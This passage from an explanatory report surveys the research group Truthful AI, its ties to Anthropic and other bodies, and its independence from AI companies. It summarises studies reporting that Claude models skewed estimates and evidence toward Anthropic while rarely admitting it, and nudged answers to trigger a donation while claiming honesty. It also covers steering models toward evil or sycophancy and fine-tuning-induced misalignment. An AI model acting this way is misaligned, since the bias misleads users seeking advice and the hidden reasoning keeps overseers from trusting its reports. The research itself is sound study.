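*Persona vectors* looks more like an Anthropic project that Evans joined. He is the only author known to be from Truthful AI, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is listed last, a place that usually goes to the senior supervisor. The researchers had a model write pairs of answers, for instance one evil and one not, and compared its internal activity for each. They could then use the difference to make a model more or less evil. They did the same for sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user. Adjusting a trait too strongly in this way makes a model write gibberish.

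*Value Leakage* had the least outside involvement of the eight papers, since Warncke was the only author without a Truthful AI affiliation. Betley proposed the project and managed it with Johannes Treutlein, who did most of the writing. According to Evans's homepage, Treutlein had been at Anthropic, so he has evidently moved back to Truthful AI. He and Karol Gałązka list no other affiliation and, unlike Dubiński and Mayne, don't credit a fellowship, so they are probably employees. If so, the group has at least five employees.

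### Anthropic

*Activation Oracles* shows most clearly what Anthropic contributes. The paper's method uses a model's internal activity, which outsiders can read in downloaded models but not in Claude, so three Anthropic employees, Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong, ran all the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5. Evans and Anthropic's Samuel Marks supervised the project together.

Among the academic authors, Clément Dumas and Julian Minder compared models before and after fine-tuning, while Arnab Sen Sharma and Daniel Wen created datasets. Nothing suggests that their universities have a wider arrangement with Truthful AI.

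The tie with Anthropic also depends on a few people. Marks co-wrote *Connecting the Dots* and *Subliminal Learning* too. Evans now lists Cem Anil and Roger Grosse, who also co-wrote *Connecting the Dots*, as being at Anthropic, and seven of the people he has mentored have worked there.

Truthful AI and Anthropic seem to arrange their cooperation paper by paper, and Truthful AI does not seem to have general access to the company. When 80,000 Hours asked whether Anthropic used persona vectors to make its models safer, Evans replied that he knew only what was public. He also said his team lacked the tools that leading companies use to train their assistants, which made it harder to study whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour does.

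### Apollo Research and UK AISI

Apollo Research was a research partner in 2024, but its connection to Truthful AI now consists mainly of advice and old acquaintance. Its *Team* page lists Evans as one of four advisers, alongside David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, the investor Yan-David Erlich and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Apollo says its advisers give feedback on its research and strategy, which suggests an informal role without the legal authority of a board member.

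Three people listed on the same page co-wrote the Situational Awareness Dataset: Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, and the researchers Alexander Meinke and Jérémy Scheurer. Evans mentored Meinke in 2023, and they wrote a paper together that year. Evans also lists Mikita Balesni, another mentee from 2023, as a founding member of Apollo. None of the table's papers from 2025 or 2026 has a known Apollo author.

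UK AISI is connected to Truthful AI mainly because it employs former mentees. One of them, Martín Soto, co-wrote *Emergent Misalignment*. Another, Tomek Korbak, wrote a 2025 paper with Balesni and Evans on how models reason without writing down the steps. These collaborations follow from earlier mentoring, and there is no sign of a formal project between the institute and Truthful AI.

### Oxford, Berkeley and other universities

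Evans's own ties to Oxford have mostly ended. His institute there has closed, and he describes his Oxford work as something he did "in the past". Some co-authorship with Oxford continued after he moved to California. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, helped write the group's 2023 paper on catching AI models in lies.

The university also has a more recent link to Truthful AI through one researcher, Harry Mayne, though this is not an institutional partnership. Mayne was first author of *Negation Neglect* and listed both Truthful AI and Oxford as affiliations on *Value Leakage*. For *Value Leakage*, he designed and ran a test in which models had to choose at random between leisure activities. He did this work with support from the Astra Fellowship and a British research council.

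Truthful AI is connected to UC Berkeley mainly through Evans's affiliation with CHAI. He listed the university as a second affiliation on *Conditional misalignment*, but listed only Truthful AI on *Activation Oracles* and *Value Leakage*. No other author in the table is known to have come from Berkeley. Evans also worked with the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt on several projects between 2017 and 2022, before the group started publishing.

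The Warsaw University of Technology could more reasonably be called the group's main academic partner than either. Five of the eight papers include at least one of its researchers, Anna Sztyber-Betley or Jan Dubiński, as an author. Dubiński led *Conditional misalignment* and ran the *Value Leakage* experiments on bias towards AI companies. But this tie is also personal, since Sztyber-Betley is married to Betley and Dubiński came through the Astra Fellowship. By July 2026 both also listed Truthful AI as an affiliation.

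Toronto appears in the author lists through Xuchan Bao and University College London through Daniel Tan, both doctoral students and former mentees. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale suffering, has appeared more often. Warncke worked on two of the papers, and Tan had added the centre to his affiliations by April 2026.

### Is the group independent of AI companies?

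Truthful AI depends on the companies it studies. Anthropic staff co-write the group's papers, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service was essential to its best-known experiment. Dubiński and colleagues used the same service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 2026. A researcher who wants to work with Anthropic again, or to get a job there, has a reason to criticize it less. Even without pressure from the company, the group might avoid certain topics, and nobody outside could tell.

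The best reply is that the group publishes results these companies would not like. In one test in *Value Leakage*, the user says they might invest in a particular AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop in the next five years. Betley and colleagues changed only the company's name (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI) and asked the question in three wordings.

When the company was Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than its average for the other five companies, depending on the wording, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 1 to 5 points lower. OpenAI's models showed almost no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the user mentioned Google. Claude often noted that it had a conflict of interest, but hardly ever admitted that this had changed its answer.

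Claude may have taken the question to be partly about whether Anthropic in particular would survive a crash, in which case the company's name should affect the answer. So the researchers also ran a test that didn't involve an investment. The user shared a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tagged one of the companies, and asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic. This difference is much harder to justify, because the question was about any company.

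The bias also affected which evidence Claude presented. In another test, a user with an interesting job was considering a better-paid but duller one at another company, and asked for relevant research. A paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful appeared in 50 per cent of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

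These results do not prove that Claude is less honest than its rivals. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, so they were more likely to find Claude's weaknesses than those of other models. GPT models may also have no bias toward OpenAI to conceal in these tests. The effects were mostly small, but a user asking for investment advice would still want to know about them. The paper also points out that Anthropic's own reports describe the same models as generally honest.

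Evans described the result without playing it down in the podcast interview that Qureshi (2026) dates to 30 June and 1 July, around the time the paper came out.

*Conditional misalignment* is also awkward for Anthropic, because it reports a weakness in inoculation prompting, a technique the company has used when training its models. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that permits a bad behaviour, for instance by stating that cheating is allowed in this exercise, so that the model does not learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked on ordinary tests, but that models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when the training was closer to Anthropic's.

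They also corrected their own group's earlier work. The 2025 paper had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes, but the new experiments found it in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from the training data. Since they were willing to find faults in their own famous result, they are probably not hiding much to please a company.

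Cooperation with Anthropic may even have made *Value Leakage* more critical. The paper thanks Marks, Cloud and Sam Bowman, all of Anthropic, for discussions and feedback. It also examines the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which outsiders normally see only in summary, so Anthropic probably gave the authors special access.

The full reasoning looked worse than the summaries. In one test, the researchers asked Claude for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told it that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on a certain side of a threshold. Claude often adjusted its estimate until it fell on the side that triggered the donation. The summaries sometimes mentioned this adjustment, but the full reasoning never did, and it almost always included a claim that the answer was honest.

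The group's reliance on company products also creates technical problems. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether other models had disclosed their bias, although they found signs in the same paper that Claude favours its own company's models when grading. It may therefore have graded Claude too leniently. This would affect the findings about disclosure, but not the differences in Claude's estimates, which the researchers could measure directly.

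Funding is less of a concern. *Value Leakage* lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences as funders of Truthful AI. Schmidt Sciences is the group's first documented funder outside Coefficient Giving's circle. Neither funder is an AI company, though Schmidt Sciences co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

The companies' influence over Truthful AI therefore comes mainly from controlling access. OpenAI could close its fine-tuning service, and Anthropic could stop lending its staff. The group has partial substitutes. *Conditional misalignment* repeated some of its experiments on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Most of *Value Leakage* needed no special access. The researchers questioned models that were already on sale and published their code and data, so any customer who doubts the result about Anthropic can repeat the test for as long as the company offers those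 models.
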